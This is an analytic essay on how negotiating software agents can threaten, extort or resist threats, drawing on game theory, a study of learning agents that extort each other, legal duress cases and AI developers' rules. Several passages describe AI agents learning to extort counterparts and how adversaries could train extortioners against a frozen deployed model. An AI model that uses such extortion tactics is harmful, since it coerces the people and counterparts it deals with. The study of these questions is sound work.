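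Kalai and Kalai acknowledge that the calculation applies only when the parties can make binding agreements, can pay each other, and are indifferent to risk. If Dana and Eli could not exchange money, for example, Nash's solution with the same disagreement point would have them toss a coin each day to decide who gets the beach. Dana would average $420 and Eli $140.

Threats also matter when more than two parties bargain. In *Cooperative strategic games*, Kohlberg and Neyman present a value for games with any number of players. It measures how much each player's position is worth, including the player's ability to threaten the others.

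### A rule that ignores the button

The *ROSE value* (short for "random-order surplus extraction") is an attempt to divide gains without rewarding people for being able to do damage. For two parties who can pay each other, it works like this:

1. Imagine a coin toss that decides who moves first.
2. The first mover chooses an action and assumes that the second will respond in its own interest. The first mover may pay the second just enough to respond differently, and keeps whatever is left of the gain.
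3. The second mover may then propose the best outcome overall. It guarantees the first mover what it would have had after step 2 and keeps the rest.
4. Each party's ROSE value is its average over the two results of the coin toss.

Nobody actually tosses the coin or plays these steps. They are a way to calculate a fair division, which the parties then adopt directly.

In the button case, suppose Alice moves first. If she presses, she has spent $500, and Bob has no reason to pay her for something she has already done, so she doesn't press. If Bob moves first, he does nothing, and Alice's best choice is again not to press. Both get 0 either way, so the ROSE value of the button is 0.

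The hot-dog vendor example shows what the rule does when both parties can act. If Dana moves first, she takes the beach. Eli would join her there and earn $100, so she pays him $20 to go to the airport, where he earns $80, and keeps $580. If Eli moves first, he takes the beach. Dana would join him and earn $300, so he pays her $60 on top of the $240 she can earn at the airport, and keeps $140. Dana then proposes swapping places, which raises their total to $680. She guarantees Eli his $140 and keeps $540. On average, Dana gets $560 and Eli gets $120, compared with $440 and $240 under the CoCo value.

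If Eli gets a free button that destroys $200 of Dana's takings wherever she works, the CoCo value changes to $340 each, so he gains $100 from owning the button. The ROSE value stays at $560 and $120. If Eli moves first, pressing the button gains him nothing, because Dana loses $200 whether she goes to the beach or the airport, and he still has to pay her $60 to choose the airport.

In a case like Alice's, where only one party can act and the other can only pay, no other sensible rule resists threats in this way. The argument runs as follows:

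1. Suppose Alice has no button and can only do nothing. Both get 0.
2. Give her a device that destroys any amount of her own or Bob's money for free. A rule that resists threats must ignore it, so both still get 0.
3. Add the $500 button. Alice could already produce the same result by destroying $500 of her own money and $10,000 of Bob's, so the button adds nothing new and both still get 0.
4. Take the device away. Having fewer options cannot help Alice, so she gets at most 0. She can also guarantee herself 0 by doing nothing, so she gets exactly 0.

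Bob then gets 0 too, as long as they waste nothing.

But this protection also hurts honest traders. In the earlier example, Alice has a machine that is worth $10,000 to Bob and that she must pay $500 to scrap if Bob doesn't take it. The CoCo value gives her $4,750 for the machine, the same as it gave her for the button. The ROSE value gives her nothing, because she would rather give the machine away than pay to scrap it.

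Every rule that meets the third of the five conditions has this problem. The machine case is the button case with $10,000 added to each of Bob's payoffs, so a rule that ignores fixed sums has to give Alice the same amount in both. A rule can treat the two cases differently only if it takes the default as an input.

Alice can do a little better by negotiating earlier. If the machine costs $3,000 to build and she contacts Bob before building it, she can refuse to build, so Bob covers her $3,000 under the ROSE value. She still makes no profit, whereas the CoCo value would split the $7,000 gain equally. A supplier whose only contribution is to do something costly for someone else would have little reason to accept the ROSE rule.

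Conditional threats are the more serious problem. Suppose that, besides pressing or not pressing, Alice can submit a program that presses unless Bob pays $9,999. If she moves first, Bob's best response is to pay, because refusing would cost him $10,000. If Bob moves first, he commits to paying nothing, and Alice's best response is not to press. On average she gets about $5,000, slightly more than under the CoCo value.

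The ROSE value therefore protects Bob from a threatener who can only do unconditional damage. But nearly every real threat makes the damage depend on the victim's reply, and once Alice can do that, the rule amounts to a coin toss over who dictates terms. It also breaks the last of the five conditions in a way that hurts Bob, because if he had no way to pay, Alice's program would be useless and he would lose nothing. Since a software agent can easily adopt a policy of making damage conditional, a principal should not rely on the ROSE value for protection.

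### Extorting a partner month by month

Alice does not need a button, or even an announcement, to take more than an equal share. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson described policies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that let one player extort the other. In the yard game, Alice could decide each month whether to cooperate by looking only at what happened the month before:

| Last month | Chance that Alice cooperates |
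|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 (about 85%) |
| Only Alice cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only Bob cooperated | 7/26 (about 27%) |
| Neither cooperated | 0 |

Under this policy, Alice's average long-run gain over the 1 a month from mutual defection is three times Bob's, *no matter how Bob plays*. The 3 is called the extortion factor, and she could change it by using different probabilities.

This is surprising, but the proof is short. Let *w* be the fraction of months in which both cooperate, *x* the fraction in which only Alice does, and *y* the fraction in which only Bob does. Over a long game, Alice must switch from cooperating to defecting as often as she switches back, give or take one switch. From the table, she switches to defecting in (2/13)*w* + (1/2)*x* of months and back to cooperating in (7/26)*y*. Setting these equal and multiplying by 26 gives

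4*w* + 13*x* = 7*y*.

Alice averages 2*w* − *x* + 4*y* above the baseline of 1, and Bob averages 2*w* + 4*x* − *y* above it. Subtracting Alice's figure from three times Bob's gives 4*w* + 13*x* − 7*y*, which we have just seen is zero, so Alice's figure is three times Bob's.

Under the three-to-one rule, Bob does best by cooperating every month. Alice then cooperates in 7 months out of 11. She averages about $373 a month and he averages about $191. If both had cooperated every month, each would have made $300 a month.

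The folk theorem already allowed lopsided patterns like this one, but both players had to follow the pattern and punish departures from it. Here Alice imposes it alone, and Bob doesn't even have to know that she has a policy. If he experiments and does more of whatever earns him more, he will drift towards cooperating every month, because his earnings rise the more he cooperates.

The arrangement wastes $36 a month compared with full cooperation. If Alice and Bob can pay each other, both would gain by always cooperating and having Bob pay Alice $80 a month, which would leave her with $380 and him with $220. Alice would then be getting the same sort of payment she got for the button.

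Bob has some leverage too. If he defects every month, he loses $91 a month compared with giving in, but Alice loses $273. Extortion works best when the extorting player doesn't adapt and the other player does. If Alice also adjusted her policy to earn more, she would soon give up extortion. For example, if Bob cooperates until she defects and then defects forever, her policy earns her an average of 1, when she could have earned 3 by cooperating.

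The policy in the table fails completely if Alice and Bob both use it and neither adapts. Alice's average payoff must then exceed 1 by three times as much as Bob's does, and Bob's must exceed 1 by three times as much as Alice's. This is possible only if both averages are exactly 1, so they end up defecting forever.

### Agents that learn to extort each other

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) report in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that extortion between *learning* agents can end much better. Their agents played 100-round Prisoner's Dilemmas. In each round, each agent got 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one cooperated, it lost 1 and the defector got 2.

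The agents were small neural networks that learned in two ways. Between games, training changed their weights, the numbers that determine a network's behaviour. Within a game the weights stayed fixed, but the network could use the history of the game so far to adapt to its opponent. Researchers call this *in-context learning*, and language models do it too.

Each agent played half of its training games against another learning agent. In the other half, it faced a randomly drawn simple opponent whose chance of cooperating depended only on the previous round. Nobody told the agents which kind of opponent they had. Under these conditions, either of two training methods taught the agents to cooperate with each other.

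Weis and colleagues then changed the training to see what the cooperation depended on. The agents ended up defecting when they trained only against another learning agent. They also did so when they still met the mixed opponents but received a description of each one at the start of the game. This contrasts with the program games of the previous section, where knowing more about the other side helped. Their explanation is that an agent that already knows its opponent doesn't need to learn how to adapt during the game, and the opponent can't influence an agent that doesn't adapt.

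To show how extortion comes into it, they separated the process into stages:

1. They trained an agent only against the simple random opponents. It learned to work out within a game what kind of opponent it faced and to play the best response.
2. They froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, steering it into cooperating on unfair terms.
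3. They took two agents that had learned extortion in this way and trained them against each other. Each one's attempts to steer the other made both cooperate more within a game, and training then reinforced this.

Two copies of the policy in the table can't do this, because they respond to the last month with fixed probabilities and never learn that the other might be worth cooperating with. In the experiment, each extortioner could also be steered. In the full training with mixed opponents, Weis and colleagues saw both agents try to extort each other early in a game and then cooperate more. When the opponent turned out to be a simple agent that didn't reward cooperation, the agents mostly defected.

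In the second stage, the extortioner trained with a standard method called *advantage actor-critic* earned about 1.25 per round, more than the 1 it would have got from mutual cooperation. The extortioner trained with Weis and colleagues' own method, which has the network predict how the game will continue, earned only about 0.9, which was more than its victim got but less than it would have got from mutual cooperation. In the third stage, pairs trained with the standard method at first moved towards cooperation, but some later collapsed into mutual defection, depending on the random starting point.

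So extortion can lead to cooperation in this setting, but not reliably. The setting is also favourable, because the two players have equal power, each can punish the other by defecting, and the only fair outcome is obvious. The experiment did not test a case like Alice's button, where Bob has no way to steer her in return. Weis and colleagues suggest that language models could learn to cooperate in the same way, since they also learn in context and train on varied material, but they did not test any.

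The second stage may be more relevant to a principal about to deploy an agent, because a deployed model is roughly in the position of the frozen agent. A company typically trains a model, fixes its weights and then lets it negotiate with anyone, adapting to each counterpart during the conversation. Anyone who can practise against a copy of the model could train an extortioner to exploit how it adapts, and the model would not get the further training that turned mutual extortion into cooperation.

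## Which threats should an agent make?

Alice's agent can threaten to press the button unless Bob pays, or to stop paying for the yard if Bob stops paying for it. The button threat takes Bob's money, while the yard threat leaves both shopkeepers better off. A principal who wants an agent to protect the yard without extorting anyone needs a rule for telling the two kinds of threat apart.

One proposed rule is that an agent should choose a policy that produces a socially optimal outcome when the other agent responds in its own best interest. The principal therefore has to decide first how to rank outcomes.

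When the other agent has already fixed its policy, the proposal is to treat that policy as an offer. Accepting the offer means responding in your own best interest. But you should sometimes refuse, even though this leaves you worse off, because if you always accept, no one has a reason to offer you anything better.

### Ten dollars and a button

Suppose Alice and Bob can share $10. Alice proposes a split in whole dollars, and Bob accepts or refuses. If he refuses, neither gets anything. Economists call this the *ultimatum game*. What Alice should offer depends on Bob's policy:

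| Bob's policy | Alice's best response | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept anything above $0 | Offer $1 | $9 | $1 |
| Accept $5 or more | Offer $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Accept $8 or more | Offer $8 | $2 | $8 |

If Bob ranks equal splits highest, the rule requires the policy in the middle row. The policy in the last row would earn him more, so the rule is not advice on how to get as much as possible.

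Refusing an offer of $4 would cost Bob $4, and he would have no reason to do it if it could not influence Alice. His policy therefore contains a threat, but the rule permits it. If Bob has already committed to accepting only $8 or more, Alice should treat this as an offer of $2 to her and sometimes turn it down. If he would accept anything above $0, she should still offer him $5, assuming she also ranks equal splits highest.

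In the button case, whether Alice should threaten Bob depends on how outcomes are ranked. If her policy is to press unless Bob pays $1,000, his best response is to pay. A ranking that puts the poorer party first rules out this policy, while a ranking by total wealth allows it, because a payment leaves the total unchanged. But if there is even a 1% chance that Bob refuses, the policy lowers the expected total by $105, so the total-wealth ranking rules it out too.

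The rule also permits some uses of the button. Suppose Bob could make $2,000 by digging up the yard, which would cost Alice $6,000 in lost trade. If Alice's policy is to press the button when Bob digs, he does best not to dig, and that outcome is better under both rankings.

### Where the rule comes from

The rule extends an idea from Eliezer Yudkowsky's online novel *Project Lawful*, in which the people of an imaginary world called dath ilan have worked out how ideally rational agents would bargain. When two such agents divide a gain, each works out what would be fair, and they try to persuade each other if they disagree. Each then accepts any offer that is at least fair, and refuses worse ones just often enough that the other has no incentive to make them.

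The people of dath ilan also believe that ideal agents would never make certain other threats, because ideal targets would ignore them. Their government therefore imposes only penalties that would be worth imposing even if they deterred nobody. For example, it exiles murderers, which protects everyone else whether or not it deters future murderers. A government that crucifies people for not paying tax benefits only if the crucifixions scare others into paying. In dath ilan's view, a state that relied on such threats would stop working if its citizens became more rational.

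In our terms, exile is a warning and crucifixion is a threat. But Bob's refusal of $4 is also a threat, and dath ilan allows it. The usual defence is that Bob only stops Alice from getting more than her share and leaves her free to get $5, whereas an extortionist wants more than ideal bargaining would give. This defence assumes we already know what a fair share is. We can't tell whether ideal agents would ignore a threat from the losses involved in carrying it out.

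It is also unclear whether ideal targets would win, since Alice could equally decide to threaten Bob whatever he does, and a principal can't decide which of them gives way.

### Testing the rule

The other agent may have several best responses. If Bob expects to lose exactly $2,000 for digging up the yard, he is indifferent between digging and not digging, but only not digging is socially optimal. The rule should therefore require that *every* best response leads to a socially optimal outcome. Raising the penalty to $2,001 is enough in theory, but Alice should leave a bigger margin in case Bob miscalculates.

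The parties may also disagree about what is fair. If Alice and Bob each believe they deserve $6 of the $10, she offers $4, he refuses, and they get nothing, even though both followed the rule. In dath ilan they would discuss fairness first, and Bob would sometimes accept the $4, but neither remedy guarantees a deal.

A less sincere principal can exploit the same freedom by declaring that a fair share depends on bargaining power, so that someone with nothing to offer or withhold deserves nothing. Its agent could then take everything and still follow the rule. One safeguard is to ask whether the principal would accept the same ranking if it were the weaker party.

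Now suppose that Alice divides the $10 and Bob has to take what she gives him. No threat or other policy of his can change her decision. If Alice ranks equal splits highest, the rule still requires her to give him $5, but she has no selfish reason to follow it. The argument for following it is moral, because it seems wrong to build software that can recognise the right thing to do but acts selfishly instead. A reader of *Incorporating Justice Theory into Decision Theory*, an essay on how agents should respond to wrongdoing, objects that this approach leaves out power. The author concedes that a selfish Alice would keep all the money unless something outside the game gave her a reason not to, but adds that even selfish agents have an interest in setting up laws that protect them from each other.

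The rule also requires Alice to predict Bob's best response, so she needs to know what he wants. Suppose digging up the yard is worth $15,000 to him. The button would destroy only $10,000 of his money, so he digs anyway and comes out $5,000 ahead. Alice loses $6,000 of trade and another $500 when she presses the button. Together they are $1,500 worse off than if he had not dug. Without the threat, he would still have dug, and together they would have been $9,000 better off than if he had not.

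### Repairing harm instead of inflicting it

The essay proposes that an agent respond to wrongdoing by looking for ways to repair the harm and prevent it from happening again, rather than ways to hurt the wrongdoer. Making the wrongdoer pay for the repair helps with both repair and prevention.

In the yard case, Alice's policy would be to demand $6,000 in compensation if Bob digs. The table shows how much richer or poorer the two become in total, assuming he pays what he owes.

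| Alice's policy if Bob digs | Digging is worth $2,000 to Bob | Digging is worth $15,000 to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −$4,000 (he digs) | +$9,000 (he digs) |
| Press the button | $0 (he doesn't dig) | −$1,500 (he digs) |
| Demand $6,000 | $0 (he doesn't dig) | +$9,000 (he digs and pays) |

Compensation does at least as well as the other policies in both columns, and Alice only needs to know her own loss, not which column she is in. However, she has a reason to exaggerate that loss.

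The essay would also have Bob share what is left. In its example, one person gains $100,000 at a cost of $20,000 to another. The person who gained would pay the other $20,000 in compensation plus half of the remaining $80,000, so each ends up $40,000 ahead. The test is what the other person would have agreed to if there had been time to ask.

Another reader asks what happens if Bob makes the $100,000 by serving customers better, and Alice is a competitor who loses $20,000 as a result. Few people would say that Bob owes Alice money for running a better shop. The essay accepts that some losses create no debt, and relies on boundaries, such as property rights, to settle who may decide what without asking. So Alice and Bob need to agree on who owns the yard before they can agree on whether either owes the other money.

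If Bob digs and then refuses to pay, Alice needs a court or a threat of her own. She could say, "Pay me $6,000 or I will press the button," and he would pay, because pressing it would leave him worse off than paying. Her threat would have the same form as the extortionist's, and only the hole Bob dug in the yard would justify it. Asking for compensation therefore changes the agent's demand, but the agent may still need a threat to enforce it.

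In some cases, compensation deters too little. A thief who is caught one time in ten and only has to return the $100 he stole that time will keep stealing. To deter him, the penalty would have to be at least $1,000, which he may not have. For such reasons, one commenter on the essay defends punishment, noting that societies have often not found anything that works better. The essay suggests extending compulsory liability insurance so that victims get their money even if the culprit can't pay. Others in the discussion accept that an agent may end up harming a wrongdoer if nothing else would stop him from doing it again, as long as the agent was looking for a way to prevent that rather than a way to hurt him.

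A bargaining agent should probably look first for a remedy that makes the victim whole, and then for the smallest penalty that protects the agreement. The social-optimality rule alone doesn't require this, because it depends only on what happens if the other agent responds well. Penalties of $10,000 and $2,001 both satisfy the rule if nobody ever incurs them.

### Is it manipulative to give someone a reason?

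A more radical objection is that shaping another agent's incentives is itself manipulative, even when it leads to cooperation. On this view, an agent should *negotiate*, which means helping the other side make an informed choice, rather than rearrange the world so that the other side's values lead it to do what the agent wants. The negotiation can be imaginary, as long as the agent arrives at its policy by thinking about what the other side would agree to if treated with respect.

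The philosopher A. J. Julius has defended a related principle, which is roughly that I should not try to get you to do something unless I have good grounds to think you will do it for reasons that don't depend on me. White (2017), in *On the Moral Objection to Coercion*, replies that this would condemn a basketball coach who tells her players they will run laps if they come late to practice. She gives them a new reason to be on time, and few people would say she wrongs them.

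An agent that never penalises anyone also can't defend cooperation. If Alice pays for the yard every month whatever Bob does, his best response is never to pay. He gets 5 a month and she gets nothing. She could try to persuade him, but if he is selfish and understands the game, nothing she says would change his mind.

The objection still suggests a useful check, which is whether the target would have agreed to the policy in advance. Bob would probably have agreed to "I stop paying if you stop," because it gets him 3 a month instead of 1. He would never have agreed to "Pay me $1,000 or I press the button," because without that policy he keeps his $1,000. A principal can apply this check without knowing how to rank every outcome.

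### Extortion and duress in law

A principal also has to consider which threats are legal. Threatening to do something illegal, such as destroying someone's money, is illegal too. The legality of a threat is harder to judge when the threatened act is lawful, such as cancelling an order or publishing a true story.

Under American contract law, someone can escape an agreement made under *duress*, meaning that an improper threat left them no reasonable alternative. The law is vague about what makes a threat improper, but Elhauge argues that courts in practice apply his test, under which a threat is *contrived* if the threatener would not have done what it threatened had it been unable to make the threat.

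His best-known case is *Alaska Packers' Association v. Domenico* (1902). A company hired fishermen in San Francisco for $50 for the season, plus two cents per salmon. Once they were in Alaska, where the company could not replace them in time, they threatened to stop work unless their fixed pay rose to $100. The company agreed, but the court refused to enforce the new terms. If the fishermen had stopped work, they would have lost their wages for the season and had to pay for their own journey home. If they had not been able to make the threat, they would have gone on fishing for $50.

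Elhauge then supposes that another firm in Alaska had offered the fishermen $90. In that case they would have left if they had been unable to renegotiate, so their demand for $100 would have been a warning. If a court refused to enforce the new terms, both sides would be worse off, because the fishermen would leave for $90 and the company would have nobody to catch its salmon.

He also argues that nobody needs a contrived threat to bring about a change that raises the parties' combined wealth. If Alice would gain $70 from a change that costs Bob $50, she can offer him $60 for it. This assumes that they can pay each other and enforce their agreement. In the yard game they had no enforceable agreement, so the threat to stop paying was useful.

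Two refinements of the test matter for bargaining agents:

- **The size of the demand.** Suppose the price of metal rises, and a supplier with a contract to sell castings at 50 cents demands 75. Its rivals charge 55 cents but can't deliver for months. The supplier may truly be unwilling to continue at 50 cents, but it would settle for 55, so the demand for 75 is contrived.
- **The stated probability.** In *Wolf v. Marlton Corp.* (1959), a divorcing couple wanted to get out of buying a house. They threatened to complete the purchase and resell to someone who would drive down the value of the seller's other plots. If they had really been choosing between such a buyer and an ordinary one, with even odds, they could have said so. By claiming certainty, they would have been threatening the other 50%.

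An agent is also making a threat if it says "My client will walk away below $900" when the client is only 50% likely to do so, even if the client has a real alternative.

The test gives no answer in ordinary haggling. Suppose a shop is worth more to its present tenant than to anyone else. The landlord says he won't go below a certain rent, and the tenant says she won't go above a lower one. Both would give way if they could not make threats, so any rent they agree on reflects contrived threats by both sides. Courts enforce such contracts anyway, since both sides are better off with them. Bob's policy of refusing less than $5 is a threat of this sort, and so is an announcement by Alice that she will never offer more than $1.

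Courts can do more when there is a standard price. In *Post v. Jones* (1856), three whaling ships found a fourth stranded in the Arctic just before winter and bought its oil for very little. The Supreme Court refused to enforce the sale. The rescuers would have profited from saving the oil at the rate that salvage law sets when there is no contract, so their threat to leave it behind was contrived. An agent whose counterpart has no other buyer should not assume that a court will enforce whatever price it can extract.

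The legal scholars Oren Bar-Gill and Omri Ben-Shahar would instead enforce any changed contract that results from a *credible* threat, because the threatener would otherwise have carried out the threat. Elhauge answers that this rewards people for making threats they would never have made if courts didn't enforce the results. His objection is stronger for software agents, which can easily make their threats credible.

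Blackmail shows why it isn't enough to ask what the two parties would have wanted. Suppose a journalist is about to publish a true story about Bob's crimes and offers to drop it for $5,000. She would have published anyway, so her offer is a warning, and both prefer the deal. But the public loses because it never learns about the crimes. Courts therefore refuse to enforce such deals even if nobody was coerced. An agent that finds damaging information about the other side should not use it to bargain just because its principal is willing to publish it.

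### Making the target responsible

Elhauge's test depends on what the threatener would otherwise have done, but White thinks that what the threatener has a right to do often matters more. A supervisor may threaten to fire an employee who doesn't hand in his reports by the end of the day, but she may not threaten to slash his tyres, even if he would much rather lose his tyres than his job. Similarly, a private investigator may refuse to look for your stolen jewels unless you pay $1,000, but a police detective may not, because looking for them is already the detective's duty.

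According to White, someone who makes a coercive threat wrongs her target by shifting her own responsibility onto them. A mugger is responsible for making sure that she doesn't shoot you. When she says "Your money or your life," she refuses that responsibility, and you now have to make sure that she doesn't shoot by giving her your wallet. She wrongs you even if she never fires, and even if she was bluffing, since you still had to take on the responsibility.

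This also explains why some threats to do otherwise permissible things are wrong. If a writer threatens to burn the only copy of his book unless you go out with him, he makes you responsible for protecting him from his own foolishness. If Red demands money to keep quiet about Gold's affair, he hands over a different responsibility. Telling Gold's spouse would do serious damage, so Red should weigh the reasons for and against it, but he lets the decision depend on whether Gold pays. White has no similar objection if Red says he will tell unless Gold confesses first, because that demand is consistent with Red taking the decision seriously.

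By this account, Alice's button threat is wrong because it makes Bob responsible for stopping her from destroying his money. His refusal of $4 seems acceptable, since he is entitled to turn down a deal, much as a car buyer can go to another dealer.

White and Elhauge disagree about cases where the threatener would enjoy doing the harm. Suppose Alice hates Bob so much that she would press the button anyway, and she offers to refrain for $1,000. Under Elhauge's test, her message is a warning, so Elhauge has to rely on the illegality of the act to condemn the message. White still considers it coercion, because Alice has no right to press the button. White's account therefore deals better with software agents, because a programmer can edit their preferences.

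However, it requires an agent to know what each party has a right to do, and the parties may disagree about that. White also treats his objection as a presumption that good enough reasons can override. This could permit the harsh penalties that sometimes protect cooperation, but an agent would still need a way to judge when the reasons are good enough.

### What AI developers' rules say

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, commits OpenAI not to allow their use for targeted or large-scale manipulation, or for undermining human autonomy. OpenAI has since revised the document, but the main changes listed for August 2026 in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern teenagers, false premises and the limits of what models can do, not bargaining.

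Whether such a commitment covers an honest threat is debatable, because manipulation usually bypasses a person's judgement, while a threat relies on it. A mugging victim who hands over his wallet has understood his situation and responded sensibly. White makes this point against theories that coercion is wrong because it impairs the victim's ability to choose. He still thinks coercion fails to respect autonomy, because the coercer had no right to present the victim with that choice. If OpenAI's commitment is meant in the same sense, it rules out extorting a person, but it is less clear how it applies when the target is another company's software.

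Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says the company wants Claude to help the people it works for and society, while avoiding unsafe, unethical or deceptive actions. The aim of helping society gives a pricing agent a reason to consider the customers who would pay higher prices if it colluded. Avoiding unethical actions would rule out Alice's button threat on almost any view of ethics. But the standard is too general to settle how hard an agent may press in ordinary haggling, where the law has no test either.

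The ban on deception also rules out bluffing, so an agent can only threaten what it intends to do. That makes its threats more believable, but also more dangerous when they fail. Bob loses $10,000 if he refuses a sincere threat, but nothing if he calls a bluff. A developer who forbids its agents to bluff therefore has even more reason to restrict which threats they may make.

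## Can an agent yield sometimes without inviting threats?

If Alice sincerely threatens to press her button, Bob's agent can pay her $1,000 or let Bob lose $10,000. Always paying would encourage her to make the threat, but if the agent never pays, Bob loses the full $10,000 whenever she threatens anyway. Under *probabilistic yielding*, the agent gives in at random, with a probability just low enough that Alice would do better on average not to threaten.

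### Unfair deals that reward nobody

The idea was first proposed for a different problem, how agents should act when they honestly disagree about what is fair. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, considers two programs that can read each other's code and play four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, they get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Over the four rounds, each program therefore gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect.

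Suppose the other program will cooperate in three rounds and defect in one, provided yours cooperates in all four. It would get 14 and you would get 9. Your 9 is better than 8, but nobody has a reason to offer 12 to a program that accepts 9, so Yudkowsky thinks you should refuse.

Now suppose the other program honestly believes that the fair result is 11 for you and 13 for itself. If you accept, you reward its self-serving idea of fairness. If you insist on 12 each, it may refuse to avoid rewarding yours, and you both end up with 8. Yudkowsky argues that you can safely accept a deal such as 10 for you and 11 for it. It then gets less than the 12 it would have had by agreeing with you, so its idea of fairness has gained it nothing. It can accept for the same reason, since you get less than the 11 it thought you deserved. His general principle is to accept an unfair deal only if the other side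 also does worse than it would under the deal you consider fair.

Stuart Armstrong, replying to Yudkowsky, proposed giving each side exactly what the *other* side thinks it deserves. Here that means 11 for you and 12 for the other program, which is better for both than 10 and 11. But the other program would get 12 whatever it said about your share, so a little spite or a small error would be enough for it to claim that you deserve only 9, which would reduce what you get.

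A small penalty removes this problem. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017), a mathematical version of Yudkowsky's idea, gives an example in which two players would get 1 each by always cooperating, but each thinks it deserves 1.1 and the other 0.8. Each player limits the other to 0.8, minus 0.1 for every unit by which its own payoff falls short of 1.1. Each ends up with about 0.77. Without the penalty, each would get 0.8, so most of the loss comes from the disagreement.

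### The formula

Yudkowsky's 2013 principle works only if a suitable deal exists, one that is worse for both sides than the fair one but better than no deal. A random choice can create such a deal out of any demand. Let

- *a* be what the threatener gets if the target yields,
- *b* be what the threatener gets from the fair outcome, and
- *c* be what the threatener gets if it has to execute the threat.

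For a real threat, *a* is larger than *b*, and *b* is larger than *c*. If the target yields with probability *p*, the threatener gets *pa* + (1−*p*)*c* on average. Threatening does not pay if this is less than *b*:

*pa* + (1−*p*)*c* < *b*, which simplifies to *p* < (*b*−*c*)/(*a*−*c*).

At exactly this limit, the threatener would do equally well by threatening or being fair, so the target should stay slightly below it. In Yudkowsky's novel *Project Lawful*, this margin grows with the demand, so asking for more always earns slightly less.

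| Threat | *a* | *b* | *c* | Target yields with probability just below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice offers Bob only $4 out of $10 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 5/6 (83%) |
| Alice won't swerve in a game of Chicken | 5 | 2 | −100 | 102/105 (97%) |
| Alice demands $1,000 or she presses the button | 1,000 | 0 | −500 | 1/3 (33%) |

The first row is the ultimatum game, with $5 each as the fair split. If Alice keeps $6 and Bob accepts just under five times out of six, she averages just under $5. If she offers him $1, he accepts slightly less than 5/9 of the time. Refusing every offer below $5 would also deter her, but Bob would then get nothing from a $4 offer instead of averaging about $3.33. Other random rules also work but waste more. For example, Bob could accept with a probability equal to the share he is offered, such as 40% for $4. Alice's best offer would still be $5, but he would reject it half the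 time.

In the game of *Chicken*, two drivers head straight for each other. If neither swerves, each loses 100. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 5. If both swerve, both get 0. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves gives each driver an average of 2, which we take as the fair outcome. If one driver, Alice, instead commits to driving straight, the other, Bob, swerves about 97% of the time. He averages about −3.8, which is worse than the −1 he would get by always swerving but far better than the −100 he would get by never swerving.

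In the button case, the fair outcome is that Alice leaves Bob alone and gets nothing. If Bob pays one time in three, then on average, out of every three threats, Alice gains $1,000 from one and spends $500 pressing the button after each of the other two, so she breaks even. Bob must pay slightly less often than that for her threats to lose money on average.

### Cheap threats are the hardest to yield to

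The formula does not include Bob's potential loss. He can swerve 97% of the time because a crash would be so terrible for *Alice* that a 3% risk of one is enough to deter her. Pressing the button costs her much less than she hopes to gain, so Bob has to make her press it often to deter her. The next table varies the cost of pressing and keeps her demand at $1,000.

| Cost to Alice of pressing | Bob can pay with probability up to | Bob's average loss if she threatens anyway |
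|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 83% | $2,500 |
| $500 | 33% | $7,000 |
| $50 | 5% | about $9,570 |
| $0 | 0% | $10,000 |

The $7,000 in the second row is Bob's expected loss, given a one-third chance of losing $1,000 and a two-thirds chance of losing $10,000. If he had paid, he would have lost $1,000. He accepts the risk of the larger loss because he hopes Alice will see his policy and never threaten him. If she threatens him anyway, he faces that risk without having deterred her.

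The size of the demand matters in the same way. Bob could pay up to 83% of the time if Alice asked for $100, but only about 5% of the time if she asked for $9,000. A threatener who wants a reliable income therefore has a reason to ask for little.

These results are discouraging for agents that negotiate with other software. A program can do many kinds of damage with almost no loss to its owner, and against such threats probabilistic yielding is nearly the same as never yielding.

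Executing a threat can also benefit the threatener. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that it signals ruthlessness and makes later threats more credible, and that a mafia member may gain respect by it. If such a reputation were worth $400 to Alice, pressing would cost her a net $100, and Bob could pay at most 9% of the time. Baumann thinks these signals harm the threatener more often than they help, but is unsure how the effects balance out. If they do harm her overall, pressing costs Alice more than $500 and Bob can yield more often.

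### Does the threatener know the policy?

A policy can't deter Alice if she has never heard of it. In *Abadarian Trades*, Udell (2022) recommends that agents commit to rejecting unfair splits at random in this way. One commenter, Dagon, objects that this advice implicitly assumes repeated dealings, in which the other side can learn and adjust its offers. If the other side can't learn or has no memory, rejecting the offer leaves the agent worse off than accepting it.

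A track record is weak evidence of the probability that an agent will yield. If Bob's agent yields a third of the time, then after 30 threats it will probably have yielded between 5 and 15 times, so Alice could easily mistake its policy for one that yields half the time. Reading the agent's code would give her better evidence, but if she can also predict the random number the agent will draw, she can threaten only when it is going to yield. The policy therefore has to be public without making the draw predictable.

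Bob must also commit to the result of the draw, just as Alice must commit to her threat. If the result is "refuse", Bob will want to override his agent, because he could avoid losing $10,000 by paying $1,000. If Alice expects him to do that, she will treat him as if he always pays.

Alice may also be able to try again. Suppose she offers Bob $4 and repeats the offer each time he refuses, up to three times in all. If his agent draws a new random number each time, the chance that it accepts one of the offers is over 99%, and Alice averages almost $6. Yudkowsky warns about a version of this in which a buyer gets half as much as it wanted at an unfairly low price, then goes next door and gets the same deal again. Bob's agent should make one draw for the whole dispute and keep to it, however often Alice repeats the offer.

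Finally, Alice may be unable to tell Bob from other targets. If 10% of the people with $10,000 always pay, the rest can pay at most 26% of the time, instead of 33%, without making threats against a random target profitable. If a third always pay, the others can never yield. If more than a third always pay, threatening a random target is profitable whatever the others do, and Bob's careful policy protects him only if Alice can tell that he follows it.

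### Does the target know the payoffs?

To find the limit, Bob has to know what Alice would gain and lose. Suppose he pays just under a third of the time because he believes pressing costs her $500, when it really costs her only $100. She then makes about $267 per threat on average. The more he thinks carrying out the threat would hurt her, the more often he pays, so she has a reason to exaggerate the harm.

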